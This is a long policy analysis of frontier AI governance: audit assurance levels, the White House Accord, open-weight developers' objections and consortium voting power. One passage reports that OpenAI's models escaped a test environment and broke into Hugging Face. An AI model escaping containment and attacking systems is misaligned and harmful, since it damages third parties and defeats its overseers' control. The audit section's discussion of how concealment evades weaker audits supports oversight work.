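| Anthropic | Developers and evaluators, possibly with agency guidance | Government, possibly through licences | Preferably government or a pooled industry fund | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use |
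| ARI | Regulator sets the minimum; developers propose tests and thresholds | Government | Government for its own examinations; developers pay private verifiers through a public fund | Penalties, or an emergency halt |
| OpenAI | CAISI | CAISI | Government for CAISI; developers hire annual auditors | Published findings and penalties for breaking duties, but no CAISI veto |
| Brookings | Industry and civil society, with government oversight | Not specified | Not specified | Enforcement of an unspecified kind |
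| Nguyen and colleagues | A process without industry money | Not specified | Neutral funders for specifications; industry for infrastructure | Not specified |
| California's SB 813 | Verifiers propose methods; the state sets conditions for approval | State agency | The assessed company may pay | Nothing automatic |

### How much an audit can establish

A public regulator still needs to know how far it can trust an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on what the company says. A higher level does not mean that the model is safer, since a thorough audit can also conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor.

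| Level and duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks or a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: at least months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
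| AAL-3: several years | Full access to all models, training data and computing records; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4: continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice site inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources | Very little, if the methods work as intended |

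Suppose Larkfield tests its model on the fifty practice networks five times and reports only the best result. An AAL-1 auditor who ran similar tests might notice the discrepancy, but would otherwise largely trust Larkfield's account. An AAL-2 auditor would be much more likely to catch it, because they would see samples of the testing logs and repeat some of the tests. But even an AAL-2 auditor could miss a second, more dangerous model that Larkfield had trained in secret. An AAL-3 auditor would have a full account of Larkfield's computing power, which should reveal a large undisclosed training run.

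AAL-4 would use methods from arms control. Inspectors might destroy samples of computer hardware to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting computing power the company had hidden. The paper suggests that a US-China safety agreement might need this much verification.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, provided that auditors standardised their methods and protected developers' intellectual property. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed further research and were unlikely before 2027.

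Some of the proposals limit which of these levels an audit could reach. Hassabis's review would last at most 30 days, so a team starting from scratch could manage roughly an AAL-1 audit, though an evaluator already working inside the company could do much more. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay, so an assessment that Larkfield funded under SB 813 could not reach it, however much access Larkfield gave.

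Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or might sell audits, so they have an interest in audits becoming more common. But the paper is unusually clear about what a cheap audit cannot show. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government.

### The White House Accord

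On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

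The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. A signatory that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break a promise to the president but no law. Under ARI's plan, the company would still face government examiners and possible penalties.

The Accord does have one advantage over the planned Standards Authority. Its signatories include Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, whose leaders had reportedly helped to stall the administration's plan for an industry-funded regulator. These companies were probably willing to sign in large part because the Accord isn't enforced. It could still make outside audits normal among companies that would have fought a law requiring them, and the assurance levels would help outsiders judge whether those audits were meaningful.

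### Objections to public control

The government's shortage of expert testers would affect any of these plans. ARI would use special hiring and pay powers, possibly through a national laboratory, and OpenAI proposes temporary government postings for AI researchers. Khan argues that with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team could be set up faster than a private market and be more independent.

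The small number of developers makes government examination more plausible, because the government does not have to hire thousands of inspectors, as it might for restaurants or factories. It does need substantial funding. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running the state's register of auditors alone could cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which does not include any model testing. ARI expects the volume of examinations to become the main constraint, rather than the government's competence. That could be true of a well-funded agency, but today's CAISI appears to be short of both people and experience.

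Rule-making is also slow. California signed SB 813 almost 16 months before the deadline for its approval criteria. In that time, the private body Hassabis proposed would have revised its tests five times if it had done so every quarter. Khan replies that some delay has a purpose. When an agency must consult the public and give reasons for a change, the companies it regulates find it harder to rewrite the rules in private.

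ARI's division of labour may be the best answer to the delay. Its regulator would revise the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, while each developer's framework would contain the specific tests and thresholds. Larkfield could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new federal rule, and examiners could still reject the replacement if it allowed only one attempt per network. The emergency power would cover dangers that arose between revisions.

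A bigger danger is that Congress removes the existing state rules before the new federal ones work. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws that address the same frontier risks. Khan warns that this could override laws such as SB 53 while CAISI is still developing its methods, leaving neither system working for a time. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework, and ARI would let states go beyond the federal minimum.

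People have good reason to worry about political control of releases, because an administration could delay a critic's model and approve a friend's, or threaten to do so to extract an unrelated favour. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat models of equal capability alike and would let developers challenge its decisions in court. It also includes an option under which the agency could impose remedies only by suing.

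Supporters can point out that the US government already stops releases, but without these protections. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria. A published standard and a judge would clearly improve on the overnight order that froze Anthropic's models in June. But a new law would not by itself repeal the export-control powers behind that order. A president who disliked the agency's decision could still use them unless Congress also limited them.

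Direct government enforcement would avoid the legal problem that FINRA faced in *Alpine*. Under ARI's plan, private verifiers report what they find, but only the government can impose a binding consequence.

The opposite worry is that private verifiers will attract customers by being lenient. Suppose California approves three verifiers, which allow one, five and ten attempts on each practice network. Larkfield's model would break into about two of the fifty networks with one attempt, nine with five and seventeen with ten, and only the first result is a pass. Larkfield would therefore have a strong incentive to choose the verifier that allows one attempt. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not help much, because a lenient verifier could charge everyone the same fee and still win the most business.

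Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers in high-stakes cases. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. If the verifier Larkfield chose reported two break-ins and the government's reported seventeen, the difference would prompt a review. The plan would also rotate verifiers and cap the share of revenue each could earn from one developer.

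California could achieve part of this under the existing law. Applicants must disclose their methods, so the agency could compare them and refuse to approve a verifier that allowed only one attempt. But the agency would need enough expertise to see why the number of attempts matters, so private verification reduces the government's need for experts but does not eliminate it.

### Developers that back both

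The companies planning the Standards Authority have also asked for public control. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block models, yet its co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body "excellent". Critics suspect that the calls for regulation are self-interested too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that some would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

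The two positions can be compatible if the private body is only a first stage, but the companies must be willing to give up control once a public agency is in place. For example, OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI certify outside assessors, while the Authority that OpenAI is helping to plan would set those assessors' qualifications itself.

Even a public regulator might use the Authority's qualifications for auditors. SB 813 requires California's agency to consider existing criteria from standards organisations and AI developers when it decides who can become a verifier. If the Authority publishes its qualifications before 2028, they will be available when California writes its own.

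## The case made by smaller and open-model developers

If California adopted the Authority's qualifications for auditors, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have shaped a public rule by first writing a private one. Smaller developers object to giving their biggest competitors that early influence. Developers of open-weight models also worry that they may be unable to meet rules written for models that run on a company's own servers.

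### Gomez's argument

Aidan Gomez, co-founder and chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes the smaller developers' case in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay Cohere published on 13 September 2026. Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecoms networks and defence ministries. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails and warns that the cost of cyberattacks is falling faster than defences are improving.

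He objects to who would write the guardrails. He argues that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies want to set safety standards for the whole world, decide how fast the technology advances, and get relief from competition rules. These powers would reinforce one another. For Larkfield, the leading companies' tests would determine whether it could sell its model, and their agreed pace might determine when it could train a better one. The relief from competition rules could then remove its best legal grounds for challenging either.

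Gomez calls this a cartel and offers two precedents. One is the US credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they graded. The other is the exemption from European competition law that car manufacturers lobbied for in 1985. The manufacturers argued that cars were complex, safety-critical machines, so they needed to control who was qualified to sell and service them.

The car precedent fits the Authority's plan to set qualifications for auditors fairly well, because in both cases a company's knowledge of its product is the reason given for letting it choose who else may work on it. The conflict of interest is worse for auditors, because they may have to tell the company that it can't sell its product, which mechanics rarely have to do.

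The charge Gomez made in his essay, published the day after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is not entirely fair to Amodei. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety measures, although lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared it would strengthen the largest firms. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that Amodei wants developers to take enough time to test and safeguard their models, and is not calling for a moratorium. Amodei also wrote that regulation covering every US frontier company would be the most effective approach.

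The charge fits the Standards Authority much better, although the companies' plan to proceed without government oversight became public only after Gomez's essay appeared.

Some critics think Amodei's support for regulation makes things worse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that Anthropic has volunteered to admit embedded evaluators and wants governments to require the same of its competitors. The cost of admitting evaluators can become an advantage for Anthropic once the state makes every developer bear it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. By comparison, Cohere was reportedly going to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in its entire next funding round, according to BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business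 of making chips*.

However, this pattern is weak evidence of Amodei's motives, because someone who sincerely believed that untested models were dangerous would also want competitors to test theirs. The cost to smaller companies is a problem whatever his motives are.

### What Gomez wants instead

Gomez's essay calls for "evidenced standards", and he wants governments to be in charge of them. Two days after the essay, he told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions will come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and that countries must coordinate globally, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026).

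Requiring evidence for proposed rules would give a small company grounds to challenge them. For example, if the largest developers proposed that every accredited assessor employ at least 200 people, they would have to show that smaller assessors miss dangers that larger ones find. If they couldn't, the rule would be rejected.

But evidence cannot settle every criterion. It can show that Larkfield's model breaks into 34 per cent of the practice networks, but not whether the limit should be 10 per cent or 5. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies being assessed. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, note that the companies that build AI also play a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations of it. A public body that wanted independent evidence would have to pay for its own tests.

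Gomez largely agrees with the supporters of public authority in the previous section, but most of their plans rely on US agencies, and a company in Toronto has no more control over those agencies than over Google. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, had already presented the alternatives as sovereign AI or "digital serfdom". When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June, he told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that depending on a single entity was a structural risk. He wants democracies to jointly back a few AI "champions" and share computing capacity. He also said that the leaders and AI executives at the G7 had largely agreed on the need to coordinate standards and regulation.

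In Toronto, Gomez praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump backed a form of self-regulation in the White House Accord, which Cohere did not sign.

Gomez says the dispute is over who writes the rules, but he also disagrees with Amodei about how fast AI development should go. In an interview with AFP in June, he dismissed talk of a pause as stupid and unrealistic and said that Canada and Europe should accelerate, according to Boursorama's *Le patron de Cohere alerte sur la dépendance technologique de l’Europe*. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he challenged "doomsday predictions" at a conference in Montréal on 16 September. Governments that shared his view might well write requirements that were not only more legitimate than Amodei's but also different in content.

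### When anyone can download the model

Now suppose Larkfield publishes its model's trained parameters. Anyone can copy or retrain them, or remove the safety filters, and Larkfield will not know who most of these people are. It may then be unable to meet a requirement that is routine for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers.

| Possible requirement | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
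|---|---|---|
| Cut off a user who attempts a cyberattack | The developer closes the account | The developer cannot reach the user's copy |
| Withdraw a model that proves dangerous | The developer switches it off | The developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies still work |
| Report serious misuse | Usage records may reveal it | The developer depends on users, victims or researchers to report it |
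| Keep safety filters in place | The developer runs them | Users can remove them |
| Let outsiders examine the model's internals | The developer must grant access | Anyone can examine the parameters |

The problem is not confined to models that anyone can download. Cohere gives customers its models to run in their own data centres, some of them disconnected from the internet, and told Nolan that it has no remote access to these systems and cannot revoke service. Customers buy the product partly for this reason, since neither Cohere nor a foreign government can switch it off. Cohere does not control how they use its models, and it has open-sourced several of them, according to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*

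Some of the public powers in the previous section would also be much less effective. If a regulator used the emergency halt that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a day after Larkfield published its model, the order could stop Larkfield from distributing more copies but would not affect the thousands already on other people's computers.

Whether a criterion is unfair to open-weight developers depends on what it measures. Suppose the criteria allow ten attempts per practice network, and Larkfield's safety filter blocks nine attempts out of ten. On Larkfield's own servers, the filter cuts the chance of success per attempt from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so the model breaks into about two of the fifty networks and passes. Once Larkfield publishes the model, an attacker can remove the filter, and the model then breaks into about seventeen. An assessor should pass the hosted version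 and fail the published one, and the developer can't reasonably call that discrimination, because the published version gives attackers more help.

A criterion requiring every developer to be able to suspend any user within an hour would be much harder to defend, because it would fail even an open-weight model that could not break into any network. Companies that sell only hosted models might write such a rule without bad intent, simply because all their own products can meet it. They would also gain from it. The American Conservative suggests that open-source models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

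A fairer standard would limit how much help an attacker could get from the model in the form the developer plans to release. A hosted service could meet this limit with filters and account controls, while an open-weight model would have to meet it without them.

Open-weight developers would still need stronger evidence before release, because they cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them. Hassabis's review would last at most 30 days. If someone discovered a dangerous capability on day 40, the developer of a hosted model could restrict it the same day. As a compromise, Larkfield could host the model for six months and publish the parameters only if nothing serious went wrong. But a hospital that needed to run the model on its own computers would have to wait, and six months without a serious incident while the filters were on would be only limited evidence that the model was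 safe without them.

### Meta and Nvidia

Meta and Nvidia are on the same side of this dispute as many far smaller companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg and Huang helped to stall the White House's plan for a supervised regulator. If so, they may have made an unsupervised body more likely.

Zuckerberg does not appear to want unsupervised coordination either. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, writes that Zuckerberg wants no part of an AI version of OPEC, the group of oil producers that coordinates output. She doubts that one will form, because cutthroat competition seems to come naturally to technology executives. If she is right, smaller companies have less to fear from a cartel, but a voluntary agreement to slow down for safety would probably collapse.

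In July, Huang published a letter in favour of open-weight AI, and Cohere and the biggest AI companies other than Anthropic signed it (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). So at least some big developers support open models in principle, but they could still help to write certification criteria that few of those models can pass.

Both companies have something to gain. Meta would probably be outside the Authority's first round and could later face standards that its competitors had written. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all exploring or developing their own. If thousands of organisations ran open models in their own data centres, Nvidia would gain customers who are unlikely to design chips themselves.

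### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Supporters of open models also have an industry body, the Open Secure AI Alliance. It launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The alliance began with about two dozen members, including Adobe and Cloudflare, and had more than 120 by 4 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), members then included BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

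Members contribute software. Microsoft provided PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon provided a language for specifying what a program may do. Okta, which sells log-in and identity technology, contributed tools for identifying AI agents. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, supplied two tools, Agent Guard and Agent Watch.

Under the alliance's first proposed guidelines, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an organisation could confidentially report an attack, a misbehaving agent or a near miss. The alliance would analyse the report, notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across its membership, and recommend improvements.

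SAFE would suit open-weight models because the organisation running the model could report a problem that the developer could not see. It would not replace testing before release, because a failure would have to occur, or nearly occur, before anyone could report it. It also matters that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, because they have first-hand records of their models' attacks in July. Hugging Face, a victim of one of those attacks, is a member, but it saw only its own side of the attack.

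Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. The Linux Foundation, which also hosts Appia, published the draft and invited comments on the code-sharing site GitHub. This process is more open than anything the Standards Authority has announced, because outsiders can read the text and object to it before it takes effect. However, commenting does not give them a vote, and only five companies out of more than 120 led the work on the initial text.

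Nvidia looks like the alliance's most influential member. It helped draft SAFE and announced the proposal on its own blog, and many of the other members probably depend on its chips. This doesn't prove that Nvidia controls the alliance, but the alliance has the same potential problem as the body the three largest developers are planning.

Security companies could also gain from the recommendations. If SAFE received thirty reports of agents using stolen passwords, it could recommend tighter identity checks, which would be good advice and would also help Okta sell its products. A fair process would let people outside the security industry check whether a cheaper remedy would work as well.

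Open licences offer some protection, because if Nvidia steered a shared tool in a direction other members disliked, they could copy the code and develop their own version. They could not copy a confidential collection of incident reports. Whoever held the reports would know which products kept failing, including competitors', so controlling access to them may matter more than controlling the wording of SAFE.

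### Objections to the smaller developers' case

Gomez's opponents can point out that he profits from the fear of dependence on US companies. His company, Cohere, received a "huge number" of inquiries after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models, and wants to become the leading supplier of sovereign AI. Europe is its second-largest source of revenue.

Gomez could reply that the founders of the Authority have larger interests of their own, and that people with no model to sell share his concern. Ramos argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that a body like the one Hassabis proposed would give AI companies too much influence over how it is run, funded and organised. She welcomes Amodei's appeal for more time, but does not want companies that profit from AI to decide alone how much risk society should accept.

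Support for openness can also be temporary. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* notes that today's major online platforms championed open access while they were growing and later sought control. A company that publishes its models to catch up with OpenAI could stop once it has. Openness may still be good for competition and research, but a standard should reward a model for being open only while its parameters are available.

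Hassabis could say that his proposal already addresses much of the smaller developers' case, because it exempts models below the frontier and gives open-source representatives seats on the board. The exemption would matter far more to many start-ups than a vote on the board.

The smaller developers reasonably answer that an exemption from testing does not oblige anyone to buy an exempt model. If a bank accepted only certified models, Larkfield would need a certificate despite its exemption. The body could also lower its thresholds and bring Larkfield in later. With two of the fifteen board seats, open-source representatives could object to a rule that excluded open-weight models but could not block it. The Authority has not said whether it will adopt either promise.

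The hardest objection to answer is that a dangerous open model poses the same risk whoever built it. An attack that takes down a hospital's network does the same damage whether the attacker's model came from Google or from a start-up with twelve employees. Gomez's demand for guardrails implies that he accepts this. Because the risk is the same, being small cannot excuse a company from testing a model with frontier capabilities.

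An open-weight developer may reply that assessors should measure what a model adds to those already available. Suppose attackers can already download a model that breaks into fifteen of the fifty practice networks, and Larkfield's breaks into seventeen. Blocking Larkfield's release would achieve little. But if ten developers each published a model that broke into two more networks than the last, the number would rise from fifteen to thirty-five without any single release looking important. A standard that used this comparison would therefore also need a fixed limit on how many networks a model could break into.

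Developers can ask for help in meeting the same limit, such as public money for tests or access to a government laboratory. They can also show that other people have checked their work. Cohere's safety framework (2025) lists third-party vulnerability testing and customer-led testing. Customer testing is particularly useful when the developer cannot see how a model behaves after delivery, but a bank testing its own system has little reason to check whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital.

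### Terms that rivals can share

Companies on opposite sides of this dispute have already agreed on some requirements. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, as did Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. According to BetaKit, the companies accepted some independent testing and common technical standards, and promised to disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks, give early warnings, and shut down systems when something goes wrong.

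Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, and neither did the US or Chinese governments. Google is helping to plan the Standards Authority, whereas Meta's chief executive reportedly helped to stop the Authority's federally supervised predecessor. A company's view of the Authority therefore does not predict its view of the Paris call.

The call is voluntary, and nobody has explained how its signatories would enforce it. The promise to shut down systems is especially difficult for Cohere, which could shut down any service it runs itself but could only ask a customer to shut down a model it had sold for use in the customer's disconnected data centre. Open-weight developers could keep the promise only if it were limited to systems they operate, which would leave out every downloaded copy of their models.

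The signatories also have yet to agree on what the common technical standards will contain and who will write them. OpenAI and Anthropic could propose the Authority's tests, and Cohere could insist on tests written by governments, without either side breaking its commitments.

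## How dominant members shape the criteria

The rules of the body that chooses the tests will partly determine which tests the signatories of the Paris call end up with. A large member can steer such a body at ten points, from the founding charter to the revision of the tests. The formal vote is only one of these points, and the others vary greatly in how visible they are to outsiders.

The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation are the closest existing examples, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to found both.

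### The charter and the definition of "frontier"

Founders decide what a consortium is for before anyone else can vote on it. Suppose the Authority's charter covered only models awaiting release. A later member who worried about models still in training would have to get the charter changed before the consortium could discuss testing them. If the founders published the charter, Larkfield could read it but would not see which purposes they had considered and dropped.

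The Joint Development Foundation, which hosts Appia, offers its projects a template charter. The foundation's *Membership Agreement* for a small patent-data project shows how one group filled it in. The agreement named the first chair and steering committee, and the project could begin once two committee members had signed. Anyone who joined later needed the committee's approval.

Appia uses the template's three membership levels, so the template is a reasonable guide to the terms its founders could have adopted, though they may have chosen different ones. Clubic reports that Appia had a workstream on the EU's AI Act from the start, so the founders had set at least one priority before other companies could join.

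The criteria also define which developers are covered. As of 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best year-old model scores 60 on the relevant tests, the newest scores 75, and Larkfield's scores 65, Larkfield counts as a frontier developer. A year later, the 75-point model is a year old, and Larkfield no longer qualifies unless its model scores above 75.

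The Forum chose this generous membership rule to admit companies beyond the current leaders. The Authority also plans to decide which models need safety tests, and the rule would be a strange way to do that. Larkfield's model would be exempt from testing in the second year even though it was just as good at breaking into networks.

Whoever picks the benchmarks can also change which models meet the published definition. Outsiders can check for this by applying the definition to models already on the market. If it treats two competitors with very similar models differently, the difference deserves an explanation.

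### What a seat costs

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and have a safety review process that could delay or suspend a deployment. It must also support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions are sensible for a safety group, but they exclude organizations that only buy the models, such as banks, and those that attackers might use the models against, such as hospitals. They also exclude developers that think the risks are exaggerated, unless they publicly say otherwise.

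Appia admits a much wider range of companies. The Appia Foundation describes its general and contributor tiers as open, but does not say the same of its steering tier. Under the host's template, general members may join every working group, while contributors may join only those the steering committee designates. Contributors also cannot vote when a group fails to reach consensus. To keep its promise that organisations can contribute "equally", Appia would need to have softened that part of the template.

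Neither body's membership information gives a price, but fees at similar organisations suggest a range. The UXL Foundation, another project with the same host, charges $20,000 a year for steering membership, $5,000 for general membership and nothing for contributors, on top of Linux Foundation dues, according to its *Membership* page. The AI Alliance charges $75,000 for a tier that includes a seat on a steering committee, and companies can join that tier only by invitation. The Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, charges up to $370,000 for platinum membership and allows only eight platinum members. Non-profits, universities and governments can join the foundation free, but without a vote or a board seat.

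The Agentic AI Foundation's silver tier costs $10,000 for a company with fewer than 100 employees and $95,000 for one with at least 5,000. This scaling makes it much easier for a small company to join, but a start-up would pay as much as Google for the top tier, platinum, which is limited to eight companies. Outsiders can see the fees and the list of members, but they rarely learn which applicants were refused.

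The Frontier Model Forum's operating board consists of representatives of its members. In its early days, the Forum promised on its *Our purpose* page to set up an advisory board within months, with members from diverse backgrounds. *Our mission* still described that board in the future tense in 2024. Appia also plans an advisory board, for academia, government and civil society. Advisers can embarrass the companies on a board by resigning or objecting in public, but they cannot outvote them.

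| | Frontier Model Forum (2024) | Appia Foundation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Independent non-profit industry association | Project of the Joint Development Foundation |
| Members | Companies that develop frontier models or deploy them at scale | Model, platform and chip companies, industrial users, assessors and an insurer |
| Admission | Evidence of frontier capability and a safety record | General and contributor tiers open; route to the steering tier not stated |
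| Funding | Member fees, with a three-year commitment; amounts not stated | Amounts not stated |
| Who governs | Board of members' representatives | Steering Committee |
| Voting rule | Not stated | Not stated; the host's template uses consensus, then a three-quarters vote |
| Outside advisers | Advisory board planned | Advisory board planned |
| Who drafts | Not stated | Members, in working groups open to all members |

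With its wider membership, Appia can more credibly claim to be balanced than the Forum. Its choices also matter more, because an assessor could fail a company using the criteria Appia writes, while the Forum publishes guidance.

### Counting votes

Suppose three founders have two votes each, six other members have one each, and a proposal needs seven of the twelve votes. If the founders always vote together, their half of the votes gives them much more than half the power.

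Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure this in 1954. In their method, members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, in random order, until one of them brings the total to seven, enough for the proposal to pass. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which that member provides the deciding support.

The founders vote together, so they count as one voter out of seven and are equally likely to join in any of the seven places. If they join first, their six votes are one short of a majority. In any other place they complete the majority, because at least one member has already joined and the six others cannot reach seven votes without the founders. The founders therefore have 6/7 of the power, or about 86 per cent, and each of the others has 1/42.

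| Founders' votes | Votes needed | Founders' share of power | Can the others pass a rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 7 | 6/7 | No |
| 6 of 12 | 8 | 5/7 | No |
| 3 of 9 | 5 | 3/7 | Yes |
| 3 of 9 | 7 | 3/7 | No |

Raising the quota to eight reduces the founders' control a little, since they now need two allies. Giving every organisation one vote reduces it far more. OASIS Open (2025), a standards consortium, limits each voting member to one vote. With one vote each, the founders have three of the nine votes, and with a quota of five they complete the majority only when two, three or four members have joined before them. The other six members could also require ten attempts per practice network over the founders' objections.

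The last two rows have the same index but very different consequences. When seven votes are needed, the six other members can no longer pass anything without at least one founder. The index combines the power to pass a rule with the power to block one, but a company needs only the power to block to keep a demanding test out of the criteria.

The main danger under the host's template would be a minority blocking decisions, because the template requires at least three-quarters of the votes when consensus fails. If all thirteen founding members sat on Appia's Steering Committee under that rule, a decision would need ten votes and any four members could stop it. Appia lists four of its founders, Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as model, platform and compute providers. The six industrial users could also block a decision, so neither group could force criteria on the other. Under the Green Software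 Foundation's threshold of 66 per cent, nine votes would be enough, so the four providers would need a fifth member to block a decision.

The template gives each company one vote, however many people it sends. It counts a company and its affiliate as a single party only if one holds more than half of the other's voting stock or decision-making authority. Microsoft and OpenAI would therefore get one vote each, since Microsoft holds only a minority stake in OpenAI.

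Attendance can matter even more than the number of votes. Under the template, a three-quarters vote counts only members that took part in at least half of the last four meetings. In the earlier example of a committee with twelve votes, assume for simplicity that each vote belongs to a separate company and that six of the companies always vote together. These six allies need three more votes. But if four of the other companies have each missed three of the last four meetings, only eight companies count, and the allies' six votes are enough to pass any proposal.

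These calculations assume that a bloc votes together, but blocs often split. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, and only two of them signed the Paris call. If the three founders in the first example voted independently, their combined share of power would fall from 86 per cent to about 52 per cent, close to their share of the votes. A founder may also have power beyond its votes, such as the ability to leave and take its models with it, which the next section covers.

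### Who writes the first draft

Voting results also leave out options that never reach a ballot. Suppose most members want a cyberattack test with ten attempts per network, but the founders' employees write a draft with only one. The members can accept the draft or go without a test, so most accept. An outsider who saw only the result would conclude that everyone agreed. Under the host's template, an electronic vote of the steering committee may offer only "yes" and "no", which gives whoever words the question even more influence.

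Some consortia put another committee between the working groups and the steering committee. At AOUSD, which develops standards for 3D graphics, a technical committee reviews the scope of each working group's plans and drafts before sending them to the steering committee with a recommendation (AOUSD, 2026). This is ordinary quality control, but a company with enough influence on such a committee could stop the ten-attempt proposal before the steering committee saw it.

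Drafting takes a lot of staff time. If a consortium had six working groups, and each needed two hours of meetings and five hours of reading a week, following them all would take 42 hours a week. Google could assign a whole team, but a start-up with twelve employees would need one of them to work on it full-time. Besides Appia, OpenAI lists eight standards bodies and industry groups it takes part in, including the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A company present in all of them can propose its preferred definition in one after another, and smaller companies will often see it only after it is established.

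Members have the most influence over the criteria in the early months. Nemko Digital (2026), an assessment firm and founding member of Appia, said at the launch in June that what members wrote in the coming months would shape AI conformity for years. It expected detailed specifications in August. A company whose lawyers needed ten weeks to approve the membership agreement would have missed most of that work.

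JTC 21 is the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

The count shows who was in a position to influence the text, but not who succeeded. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and engineers from Siemens and Google may want opposite things. Consultants are the hardest to classify, because an outsider often can't tell which client, if any, they represent.

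Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, rather than companies drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and about a thousand participants could comment. But the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the big model providers had met the drafters in dedicated workshops, while most other participants had far less contact with them.

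The European Commission rejected the charge of privileged access. It had invited the providers to separate workshops because they would have to follow the Code, and it had promised to share minutes with the other participants. These are fair reasons for holding the workshops, but they do not fully answer the complaint, because a small developer who reads the minutes usually learns what Google argued too late to respond in the same meeting.

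Between the second and third public drafts, large-scale illegal discrimination moved off the list of risks that every provider of the most capable models had to assess. The drafts did not show who had persuaded the experts to make this change. Not every large company with access got what it wanted; Meta refused to sign the final Code.

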